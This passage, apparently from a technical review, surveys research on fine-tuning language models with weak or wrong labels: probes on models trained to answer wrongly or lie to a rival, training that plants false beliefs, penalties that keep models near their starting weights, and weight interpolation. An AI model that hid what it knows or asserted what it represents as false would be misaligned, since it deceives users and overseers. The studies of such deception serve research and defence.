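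The labels in all these experiments were correct, and the bias came from which pictures or sentences appeared together. A labeller who prefers long answers creates a similar shortcut but also gives some wrong labels, and training on those penalises the correct feature. The repair would also need comparisons in which length does not predict the label and someone has reliably marked the better answer.

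### Models trained to answer wrongly

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained on wrong labels. They fine-tuned each of eight pretrained models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a mistaken rule if the name was Bob. For example, a sum was labeled correct for Bob only if its first digit was one too high.

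The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. A probe would reproduce Bob's mistakes if it had learned to predict the model's output, but not if it had learned to detect the truth. They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. That recovered 75 percent of the gap between probes trained to predict Bob's answers, which scored 0.53 against the truth, and probes trained on all of Alice's questions, which scored 0.87 on her hard ones. Averaged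 over all but the largest model, recovery in this test was 76 percent with LoRA and 69 percent with full fine-tuning.

In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's false output instead. Those layers still contained information about the truth, since a probe trained on Bob's questions with correct labels reached 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's questions.

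These results are encouraging, but the training required each model to keep track of the truth so that it could answer as Alice. Training a reward model only on one biased labeller's choices includes no such requirement. The probes were also sensitive to wording. Average recovery for one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 63 to 41 percent when the phrasing of the questions varied. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a similar weakness. A direction that almost perfectly separated models trained on correct answers from models trained on incorrect ones dropped to near chance when the questions were paraphrased.

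A probe may also produce an answer that the model never computed. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that a probe trained on correct sums learns to do the arithmetic itself from the numbers represented in the features.

Probes can also make knowledge look erased when it is not. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. On ally trials, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. On the rival trials of a Gemma-2-9B model that always lied to rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer. This is almost perfectly wrong, as it would be if the probe detected the expected answer. A probe trained on both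 kinds of trial, with correct labels, scored 1.000. Since the bit is written in the prompt, the second probe may be reading a copy of the input, so the experiment shows how a probe can mislead but not that stored knowledge survives training.

A probe may fail even when the model still represents the correct answer. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that probes scored below chance when the prompt included a wrong answer attributed to a doctor, and concluded that this hint had erased the correct answer from the model's features. But the probes were trained on prompts without the hint, where the model's own answer was often correct, so they may have learned to detect the answer the model was about to give.

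### Training that replaces the true answer

In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues removed the truthful context altogether. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a model that already follows instructions, on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The answers came in five grades, from slightly wrong to nonsensical.

After fine-tuning, the model's written answers to new questions in the same subject were about as wrong as the answers it had trained on. But when it had to choose between a true and a false answer, it still gave the true one a higher probability. Probes for truth gave a result in between, separating true from false answers less well as the training answers became more wrong. Some of the knowledge was clearly hidden, but the model's internal features had also changed.

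A second experiment shows that training can go further and replace a true belief with a false one. The researchers chose 12 recent events for which the model strongly favoured the real outcome, and wrote two training sets for each. The first came from instructions to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false. The second came from a description of a world in which the false outcome had happened, with all its consequences. Both sets taught the model to state the same falsehood, but after training on the second, a probe usually rated the false outcome as more true than the real one. Whether the true belief survives depends on how the training data present the falsehood, as well as on how false the data are.

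After training on the first kind of data, the more strongly the probe still favoured the true outcome, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 over the 12 facts. The coherent false story caused less misalignment than the bare instruction in 11 of the 12 cases. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the model becomes misaligned because it asserts what it represents as false, although a correlation over 12 facts cannot establish the cause. If they are right, preserving a model's knowledge while wrong labels train it to contradict that knowledge could make its behaviour worse.

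A weaker probe reading does not prove that the model's belief has changed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a readout fitted to the original model, which gave false statements a falsity score of 1.74. After the researchers trained models to accept false facts, the score for the same statements dropped to between 0.31 and 0.34. They note that the models may have stopped treating the statements as false, or that training may have changed the features so that the old readout no longer fits. The trained models kept to a false fact in 47 to 55 percent of conversations in which someone pushed back, compared with 0.6 percent for the original, which suggests that a poorly fitting readout is not the whole explanation. Training a new probe for each model can also give misleading results. Jayabahu compared different instructions given to one unchanged model and found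 that, for one instruction, a newly trained probe scored 0.080, while a probe carried over from another instruction scored 0.986.

A gap between a model's features and its answers can exist before fine-tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested base models on negated statements about which country a city is in. In OLMo 2's base model, probes identified every true statement, but the model answered "False" almost every time. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the answers, so it brought out knowledge that pretraining had left hidden. On statements about a wider range of facts, OLMo 3's answers and the probes' accuracy both got somewhat worse during later training, which looks more like a real loss of knowledge.

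### Recovery without reliable labels

Most of these recoveries used correct labels. Zheng and colleagues retrained on them, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new output layer to them, and Burns and colleagues trained a probe on them after weak-label fine-tuning. Developers who had enough correct labels for the hard cases would not need weak ones. So even if the hidden-knowledge view is right that a model retains what it knew, it may offer developers little help in recovering that knowledge.

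The best reply is that people can label easy cases and rely on the probe to generalise to hard ones, as Mallen and colleagues' probes did. But Jayabahu's objection applies here too, because a probe trained on easy cases, like the reporter in the vault example, could track either the truth or what a person would believe. Methods that need no labels have not solved the problem. One of them searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts. In Mallen and colleagues' hardest test, it recovered 54 percent of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when fitted to all the data, including Bob's.

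Facts also differ from preferences in that each fact, such as an invented person's employer, is a separate item, and a researcher can check whether it is still there. A judgment about which of two answers is better draws on many features at once, so there may be no single stored item to recover. Palit and colleagues demonstrated the common shift only for factual recall, and it has not been shown for preference labels.

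In its simplest form, the shift from fine-tuning moves the final features of every response by the same vector. This could not hide a preference, because a reward model's linear head would add the same amount to every score and leave the gaps between scores unchanged. To change a preference, the shift would have to differ between the two responses, for instance by being larger for longer ones. Training might then never reverse it, because a labeller's preference for longer responses remains useful for predicting the labels, much as a product's name remained useful to OLMo 2 for guessing the product's manufacturer.

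The edit that restored OLMo 2's facts uses no labels, so developers could try it on a reward model trained by a weak supervisor. They would still need some correct comparisons to check whether the edit had removed the supervisor's bias or the part of the task the supervisor taught correctly.

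## Penalties that keep a model near its starting point

Palit and colleagues restored lost facts by removing part of the change that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights. Developers can also limit the change while training is under way, by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = error on the labels + strength × distance from the starting model.

The penalty can measure the model's distance from its starting point in weights, outputs or features. On the distortion view, any of these should help, because the damage comes from moving away from that point. They are less promising on the imitation view, because the loss on the labels still rewards the model for reproducing the labeller's mistakes.

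### Distance between weights

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommend a penalty they call L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

penalty = (α/2) × Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)².

The penalty grows with the square of each weight's distance from its starting value wᵢ⁰, and α sets its strength. Moving a weight by 0.2 is therefore penalized four times as much as moving it by 0.1. Ordinary weight decay, a standard part of training, has the same form with zero in place of wᵢ⁰, so it pulls a pretrained model away from what it has learned.

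Li and colleagues tested image classifiers on new tasks with 30 to 100 training images per class. L2-SP was 1 to 5 points more accurate than weight decay on the new tasks, and it preserved much more accuracy on the original task. A network pretrained to recognise 365 kinds of scene lost 24.1 points on that task after ordinary fine-tuning on indoor scenes, but only 5.3 points with L2-SP. They measured these losses by reattaching the original output layer to the fine-tuned features without retraining it, so some of the 24.1-point loss may reflect knowledge that was still in the features and that a new output layer could have recovered.

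Their approximate analysis shows where the penalty has most effect. Suppose the labels alone would move a weight from w⁰ to w*, and let h be the curvature of the label loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from w*. With the penalty, the weight ends at

(h·w* + α·w⁰) / (h + α).

With α = 1, a weight with curvature 9 moves 90 percent of the way to w*, while one with curvature 0.1 moves only 9 percent. The penalty therefore mostly blocks changes that the labels only weakly support. A labeller's preference for long answers affects a large share of comparisons, so it probably produces high curvature, and L2-SP would do little to stop the model from learning it.

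L2-SP treats all weights as equally important. An older method, elastic weight consolidation or EWC, does not. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, designed it for networks that learn one task after another. They compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight in place and is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task:

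penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Weight i has old value θᵢ* and Fisher information Fᵢ. To calculate Fᵢ, researchers run the old model on inputs from the old task, measure how much the log-probability of its answers changes when weight i moves slightly, and average the square of that change. For small weight changes, the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions on the old task is roughly half the sum, over all weights, of Fᵢ times the squared change in weight i.

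Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 0, and the new task requires them to add up to 1. The old task depends heavily on the first weight, with F = 10, and hardly at all on the second, with F = 0.1. If the new task's loss is half the squared error and λ is 1, EWC moves the weights to 0.009 and 0.901. Their sum is 0.91, so the network has learned most of the new task, and the old task's loss has risen by about 0.04. An equal penalty would move both weights by the same amount, so reaching the same sum would put each at 0.455 and raise the old task's loss by 1.05, or 25 times as much. If the equal penalty were strong enough to keep that increase at 0.04, the sum would reach only 0.18.

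Kirkpatrick and colleagues found this pattern in a real network. The network learned to read handwritten digits, then learned to read them with the pixels of every image shuffled in the same way. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly. With EWC, it learned the new task and retained the old one. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in a paper of the same title and also found that EWC led to much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

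However, when Li and colleagues added Fisher weights to L2-SP, the performance lost on the old task shrank by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, and accuracy on the new task did not improve. Their new tasks resembled the old ones, so the network may have needed only small changes, which are possible even when the same penalty applies to every weight.

To apply EWC, developers need inputs on which the model uses the knowledge they want to protect, such as its judgment of honesty. They don't have to label these inputs, because the calculation uses the model's own answers. But a weight that matters only on inputs missing from the sample gets a Fisher value near zero, so the penalty does almost nothing to stop training from changing it.

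### Distance between outputs

Many small changes to weights can add up to a large change in what a model does. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, therefore compare outputs instead. They start from a network that classifies images for an old task and add a second output layer for a new one. Before training, they run the original network on the new task's images and record the probabilities it gives to the old task's classes. Training then minimises

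loss on the new labels + λ × cross-entropy between recorded and current probabilities.

The method first takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives unlikely classes more influence. A 90–10 split, for example, becomes 75–25. The method uses the network's outputs on new images and needs no old ones.

That is also its weakness, because the penalty acts only on the inputs where developers compute it. In six pairs of old and new tasks, involving objects, scenes and bird species, the penalty prevented 53 to 72 percent of the accuracy loss that fine-tuning caused on the old task. When the old task was recognising objects in photographs and the new one was reading handwritten digits, it prevented only 28 percent. Li and Hoiem had expected this poor result, since a network's output for a digit reveals little about how it recognises a dog.

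In all of these comparisons, the new output layer was trained before the other weights, as Kumar and colleagues later recommended. In one case, this step helped more than the penalty. When Li and Hoiem fine-tuned an object classifier on bird species, its accuracy on the old task was 42.5 percent after plain fine-tuning, 50.9 percent when the output layer was trained first, and 54.7 percent when they also added the penalty.

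Preference training, in which a language model learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly, uses an output penalty too. Lambert describes the reward as at best a stand-in for what people want, so training has to limit how far the model pursues it. The usual way is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where r is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to that response, and π₀ is the probability it gave at the start. The average of the logarithm, over responses the model writes, is the KL divergence from the new model to the old one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report that practitioners adopted this penalty to keep training stable and to stop models from exploiting the reward, as Stiennon and colleagues did in 2020 when training models to write summaries. It later turned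 out to reduce forgetting as well.

If training fully maximises this quantity, each response ends with a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the starting model, π₀, gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the reward model mistakenly scores the wrong answer one point higher. With a penalty strength of β = 1, the probability of the right answer falls to 0.77. With β = 0.5 it falls to 0.55, and with β = 0.25 to 0.14. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its original answer, even when that answer is wrong and the reward model is right. Preference training normally starts from an instruction-tuned model, so π₀ already reflects earlier labels, and the penalty does not restore any knowledge the base model lost in that earlier training.

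### Distance between features

A third group of methods penalises changes in a model's internal activations. In an early version, Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016, *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*) froze the output layer and penalised half the squared distance between the old and new features in the last hidden layer, using only images from the new task. One network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99.3 to 59.9 percent after ordinary training on photographs of house numbers. With the feature penalty, it fell only to 97.4 percent, but accuracy on house numbers was 83.8 percent, compared with 87.8 percent after ordinary training.

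In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to large pretrained image models, mainly CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images. They also introduced a measure of the damage, called *concept forgetting*. To test whether a model fine-tuned on satellite images can still recognise traffic signs, for example, they train one linear probe on the original model's features for traffic signs and another on the fine-tuned model's. Concept forgetting is the drop in accuracy from the first probe to the second. Because each model gets its own probe, a mismatch between new features and an old output layer does not count as forgetting.

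Their penalty is the average, over the fine-tuning images, of

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)‖²,

where Φ₀(x) and Φ(x) are the original and current features of image x. They join features from layers throughout the network into one long vector, because preserving only the last layer worked much less well.

The table gives the average change in probe accuracy on other datasets, in percentage points, after fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset. The last three methods first train a probe, then use it as the initial output layer.

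| Fine-tuned on | Plain fine-tuning | Probe first | Probe first, L2-SP | Probe first, feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | −11.1 | −8.7 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Satellite images | −5.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| Traffic signs | −5.9 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

The feature penalty also reduced accuracy on the new task less than L2-SP did. Accuracy on traffic signs was 98.5 percent without a penalty, 97.8 percent with the feature penalty and 95.0 percent with L2-SP. Although Mukhoti and colleagues computed the penalty only on the fine-tuning images, features for other datasets also stayed close to their original values. Covering only the training inputs is a theoretical weakness of such penalties, but it was less serious here than in Li and Hoiem's digit experiment.

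These results show a limit to the hidden-knowledge view, at least for image models. An 11-point drop for a freshly trained probe means that some concepts had become harder to read from the features, not just that the output layer had stopped using them. Briefly retraining the whole network might still have recovered them, but Mukhoti and colleagues did not test this. They also warn that a method that preserves a pretrained model's behaviour will preserve its biases.

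### One wrong label under each penalty

None of these experiments included a less capable labeller. The two-layer network from the discussion of distortion shows what could happen with one. It computes v·Bx, and the right answer is the sum of the two inputs. This time the network starts correct, with v = 1 and B = (1, 1). It trains on a single example, x = (1, 0), whose true answer is 1, but the labeller gives 0.5. The loss is half the squared error. L2-SP and EWC each have a strength of 0.5. The output penalty is half the squared change in the output, with a strength of 1. The strength of the feature penalty does not affect where training ends.

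| Penalty | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | First entry of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| L2-SP | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| EWC, Fisher values from (1, 0) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| EWC, Fisher values from (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Output penalty on (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Feature penalty on (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Both correct outputs are 1. EWC preserves the answer for (0, 1) perfectly if the developer included that input when calculating the Fisher values. Otherwise, it does no better than L2-SP. An output penalty computed on (0, 1) would also protect that answer.

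The feature penalty gives the worst answers in the table. Training can fit the label without incurring the penalty by leaving the features unchanged and lowering v to 0.5, which carries the labeller's full error over to (0, 1). Freezing the output layer, as Jung and colleagues do, would prevent this. But a reward model's output layer is usually new, so it has to be trained on labels before freezing it is useful.

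Retraining v on the correct label would correct both answers, as with the probe on frozen features in the earlier example. A feature penalty can therefore preserve what the model represents while its behaviour follows the labeller completely.

The numbers in the table would be the same if 0.5 were the correct answer for (1, 0) and the starting model were wrong. In that case, L2-SP and the output penalty would keep the model close to its original error. A penalty helps to the extent that the starting model is more reliable than the labels, and developers who rely on weak labels usually can't check whether it is.

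### Why training on a model's own answers moves it less

Some kinds of training keep a model close to its starting point without any penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers written by someone else, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own answers (*on-policy* training). They trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no KL penalty.

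Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning consistently lowered them, most sharply for the models trained on mathematics.

Finding out why required hundreds of training runs, so the researchers used a small image network. They first trained it to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. On the digit task, any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so the network can be perfectly accurate with many different sets of output probabilities.

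Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model to the new one, measured on the new task. A curve fitted to KL divergence alone explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96) across training methods. The R² was 0.58 for weight changes scaled by Fisher information, 0.34 for the plain sum of weight changes, and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in the features. For the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71.

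These correlations don't show that penalising changes to weights or features fails, because no penalty held those distances down in the runs being compared. There is stronger evidence that changes in the network's outputs matter. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate answers were closest to the original network's probabilities, and used them as labels for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did after reinforcement learning. When they trained a network on the answers of one that had been through reinforcement learning, it forgot about as little as its teacher. Forgetting therefore depended on the set of answers used for training rather than on the training algorithm.

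An example shows why on-policy training finds nearby solutions. Suppose a model gives one right answer, A, a probability of 0.5, another right answer, B, 0.1, and a wrong answer, C, 0.4. Rewarding correct answers removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so the probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence from the new model to the old is 0.51, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If a supervised dataset contains only B, a model that learns it perfectly is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30.

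Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the accurate model closest to the starting one, under idealised conditions that they acknowledge neural networks do not generally meet. The proof also measures closeness by the divergence from the new model to the old, whereas the divergence from the old model to the new predicted forgetting best. In the image experiment, the two divergences predicted forgetting almost equally well, with R² values of 0.93 and 0.96.

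When the grader makes mistakes, a model can stay close to its starting point and still get worse. If the grader in the example accepts A and the wrong answer C but rejects B, the probabilities become 0.56 for A and 0.44 for C. The model has moved by only 0.11, much less than with the accurate grader, but it is now wrong slightly more often than before. The experiments didn't test this kind of error, because their rewards were accurate and, for mathematics and chemistry, the researchers had kept only written solutions with the correct final answer. Their results are about forgetting caused by movement.

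Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the language models kept their older abilities in common-sense reasoning, academic knowledge, programming, following instructions, and avoiding popular falsehoods. The benchmark for avoiding falsehoods, TruthfulQA, comes closest to testing alignment-relevant knowledge. These tests measure only outputs, so a model that scores lower could still have the knowledge without expressing it. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared the models' internal features on random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means that the paragraphs have the same pattern of similarities to one another as in the original model, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. They did not use probes to check which knowledge had survived.

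### Anchored fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning is much cheaper than reinforcement learning, so researchers have tried to make it move models less. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, combine a KL penalty with a change to the ordinary loss. They multiply the loss on each token by p, the probability the model currently gives it, and treat p as a constant when calculating the update:

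loss = −p × log p + λ × KL(starting model ‖ current model).

The first term reduces the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In Tomihari and Sato's formula, a wrong label with a probability of 0.05 had nineteen times the influence of a right one with a probability of 0.95. Multiplying by p makes their influence equal, since 0.05 × 0.95 equals 0.95 × 0.05. Zhu and colleagues were not trying to handle wrong labels, but this term makes training depend on the model's existing predictions, as the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues does. It should fail in the same way when the model is confidently wrong.

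On medical questions, the KL penalty helped only when combined with this reweighting. The base model, Llama 2 7B, averaged 31.4 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised the average to 33.4 percent, but with a KL penalty it was 31.0, below the base model. Reweighting alone gave 29.2 percent, and reweighting with the penalty gave 42.0. On mathematics, with another model and 100,000 examples, the penalty barely changed the results of ordinary fine-tuning, but adding it to the reweighted loss raised the average from 26.0 to 30.5 percent.

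These scores measure how well the models learned the subject they trained on. Zhu and colleagues say they did not systematically study which abilities their method might lose, so the results are not evidence that the anchor preserves other knowledge.

The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later use of anchored fine-tuning, on a model with 744 billion parameters. At each position, the penalty depends only on the probability of the token in the training text. The model can therefore shift probability among the other tokens without directly increasing the penalty, so this penalty constrains the model less than a full KL divergence would.

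LoRA constrains a model by restricting the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, rather than by penalizing distance from the starting point. This restriction reduced new learning in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the LoRA version used a learning rate 25 times as high as full training but reached 39.5 percent on the medical questions, compared with 42.0 percent. It may also preserve more of what the base model knew, since Mallen and colleagues' probes recovered the truth slightly better after LoRA than after full fine-tuning.

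The number of directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights does not seem to determine how much a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both changed the weights in all available directions, but one caused far more forgetting than the other. Low-rank updates can also cause forgetting. Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 on text about invented people and found that most of the early loss came from a single direction of change in each weight matrix, which even a rank-1 LoRA could produce.

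## Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models

Developers have to choose a penalty before training starts. *Weight interpolation* leaves training unchanged. Developers fine-tune as usual, then average each weight with its value in the original model:

θ = (1 − a) × θ_old + a × θ_new.

The mixing weight a runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). Trying another value requires no new training. With LoRA, interpolation multiplies the small addition to each weight matrix by a.

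In the two-dimensional example of distortion, where the right answer is the sum of the inputs, fine-tuning moved the output weight from 0 to 0.786 and the first feature weight from 1 to 1.272. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights gives 0.393 and 1.136, so the model multiplies the first input by 0.447 and the second by 0.393. These multipliers should be equal. Averaging brings the ratio of the second to the first closer to 1, from 0.786 to 0.880, but it also lowers the output for the training input from the correct value of 1 to 0.447.

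This is a good trade if only the ranking matters. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1.2) have sums of 1 and 1.2. The fine-tuned model ranks them in the wrong order, with outputs of 1 and 0.94, while the halfway model ranks them correctly, with outputs of 0.447 and 0.472. The halfway model is much worse for a task that needs exact values. Reward models fall in between. Their accuracy on comparisons depends only on the order of the scores, but preference training also uses the gaps between scores, and halving every score has the same effect on that training as doubling the KL penalty β.

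Interpolation can also reduce the effect of a wrong label. In the example used to compare penalties, the network started correct and was trained on a label of 0.5 where the true value was 1. After fine-tuning, its outputs on the two test inputs were 0.50 and 0.71. The halfway model gives 0.73 and 0.85, and a mixing weight of 0.7 gives 0.63 and 0.79, the same as L2-SP. But if 0.5 had been the right answer and the original model wrong, the halfway model would have kept almost half the original error.

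### Why the models in between can work

If two networks started training from different random weights, averaging their weights typically produces a network that does no better than guessing. The two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, so the average mixes neurons that do unrelated jobs. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so its neurons mostly keep their roles.

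If fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, the kernel approximation also applies, and the mixed model's output is roughly the average of the two models' outputs. In the two-dimensional example, averaging the weights gives 0.447 for the training input, compared with 0.5 from averaging the outputs.

In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022), Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then generated text from mixtures of their weights. The text became steadily more positive as the weight on the positive model grew, and its quality stayed stable throughout. Moving the original model's weights along the difference between the two copies gave almost the same results as running all three models and combining their outputs.

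When the approximation holds, the mixed model's error is the weighted average of the two models' errors. If the original model scores a response 0.2 too high and the fine-tuned model scores it 0.2 too low, an equal mix scores it correctly. If both score it 0.2 too high, every mixture does too. Interpolation therefore works best when the two models make different mistakes.

### Image classifiers

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) popularized the method in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They used CLIP, which can classify images without any fine-tuning by matching them to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned it on ImageNet with correct labels and tested it on five other collections, whose images included sketches, sculptures, and photographs chosen because they had fooled an earlier classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

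| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned, all weights | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Halfway between them | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Fine-tuned, output layer only | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Halfway, output layer only | 83.7 | 75.9 |

The model with weights halfway between the original and fine-tuned models outperformed both of them on ImageNet and on the shifted images. To see why averaging helps, the researchers looked at the case where only the output layer is fine-tuned, because averaging the weights is then exactly the same as averaging the outputs. The original and fine-tuned models often disagreed when one of them was right. On the shifted images, the original model usually had the larger gap between its top two scores, so the averaged scores tended to favor its answer. On ImageNet, they tended to favor the fine-tuned model's answer.

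Wortsman and colleagues also tried lower learning rates, shorter training, a penalty on the distance from the original weights, and a moving average of the weights during training. Only the moving average matched the best mixtures. This is stronger evidence for interpolation than for the penalties in the previous section, at least when the labels are correct and the original model can already do the task.

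Averaging with the original model makes sense only if that model has a usable output layer, which CLIP gets from its captions. The original model need not be very accurate. On two datasets, one of satellite images and one of wildlife images, it was less than 30 percent accurate, and the halfway model still beat the fine-tuned one on shifted data by 3.5 and 6.2 points.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the abilities a language model loses in preference training the *alignment tax*. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured it on OpenLLaMA-3B in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first trained the model to follow instructions, so preference training started from the instruction-tuned model, not the base model. In each round, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model scored the responses, and the model trained on the highest-scoring one for each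 prompt.

As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues compared several remedies by how much ability each preserved at a given level of reward. Interpolation did better than nearly all the others, including early stopping, LoRA, and penalties on changes in weights or outputs. In a separate test with another training algorithm, it also beat the usual KL penalty. Mixing in pretraining text, up to four times as much as the preference data, beat interpolation only on reading comprehension.

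Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features. In their theory, each model uses n features, each of which fails with probability p, and its accuracy rises with (1 − p)√n. If the models share m features and work on the same task, the average model's accuracy rises with

(1 − p) × √2 × n / √(n + m).

If the two models have 100 features each and share none, averaging raises the factor multiplying (1 − p) from 10 to 14.1, the same as for a single model with 200 features. If they share all their features, averaging has no benefit. Lin and colleagues expected the benefit to be greatest in the lowest layers, where different tasks need similar features. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved.

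The theory treats failures as random, so it explains how averaging could reduce accidental errors but not a labeller's consistent preference for long answers. The experiment has a similar limit because it measured alignment with the researchers' own reward model, and a mixture that kept that model's mistakes would have looked like a success.

Lin and colleagues also gave the lower, middle and upper parts of the network separate mixing weights. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model, this raised the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4's own from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, and its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. They recommend an average mixing weight of 0.2, which by their formula means that only a fifth of the mixture comes from the preference-trained model. They report no loss of reward at this setting, which would be less surprising if the fifth came from the earlier model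 instead.

### Accuracy, calibration and diversity

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed the weights of true base models with those of their official instruction-tuned versions, using the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Their main method follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but a straight line mostly gave similar results.

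They measured *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They grouped answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. If a model is 90 percent confident in every answer and right 40 percent of the time, the error is 0.5.

Instruction tuning made calibration much worse in every model tested. On the science questions of GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 percent to over 90, with little change in accuracy. The table shows how mixing the weights affected Gemma 3 12B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MATH contains competition problems. ToxiGen is a safety test based on hate speech, and higher scores are better. All columns except calibration error are in percent.

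| Weight on the instruction-tuned model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, the model with equally averaged weights is more accurate than both the original and the instruction-tuned model, and it has half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned model. Dividing the instruction-tuned model's raw scores by a constant could also improve calibration, but it could not raise accuracy because the same answer would still score highest.

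Mixing also made outputs more varied. Instruction-tuned models tend to repeat similar answers, and some mixtures of Gemma 3 12B produced more distinct ideas without becoming less useful. On SimBench, where a model predicts how groups of people answered survey questions and behaved in experiments, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit in mathematics, where mixing weights from early and late in fine-tuning kept the variety of the early model's solutions and the late model's accuracy on a single attempt.

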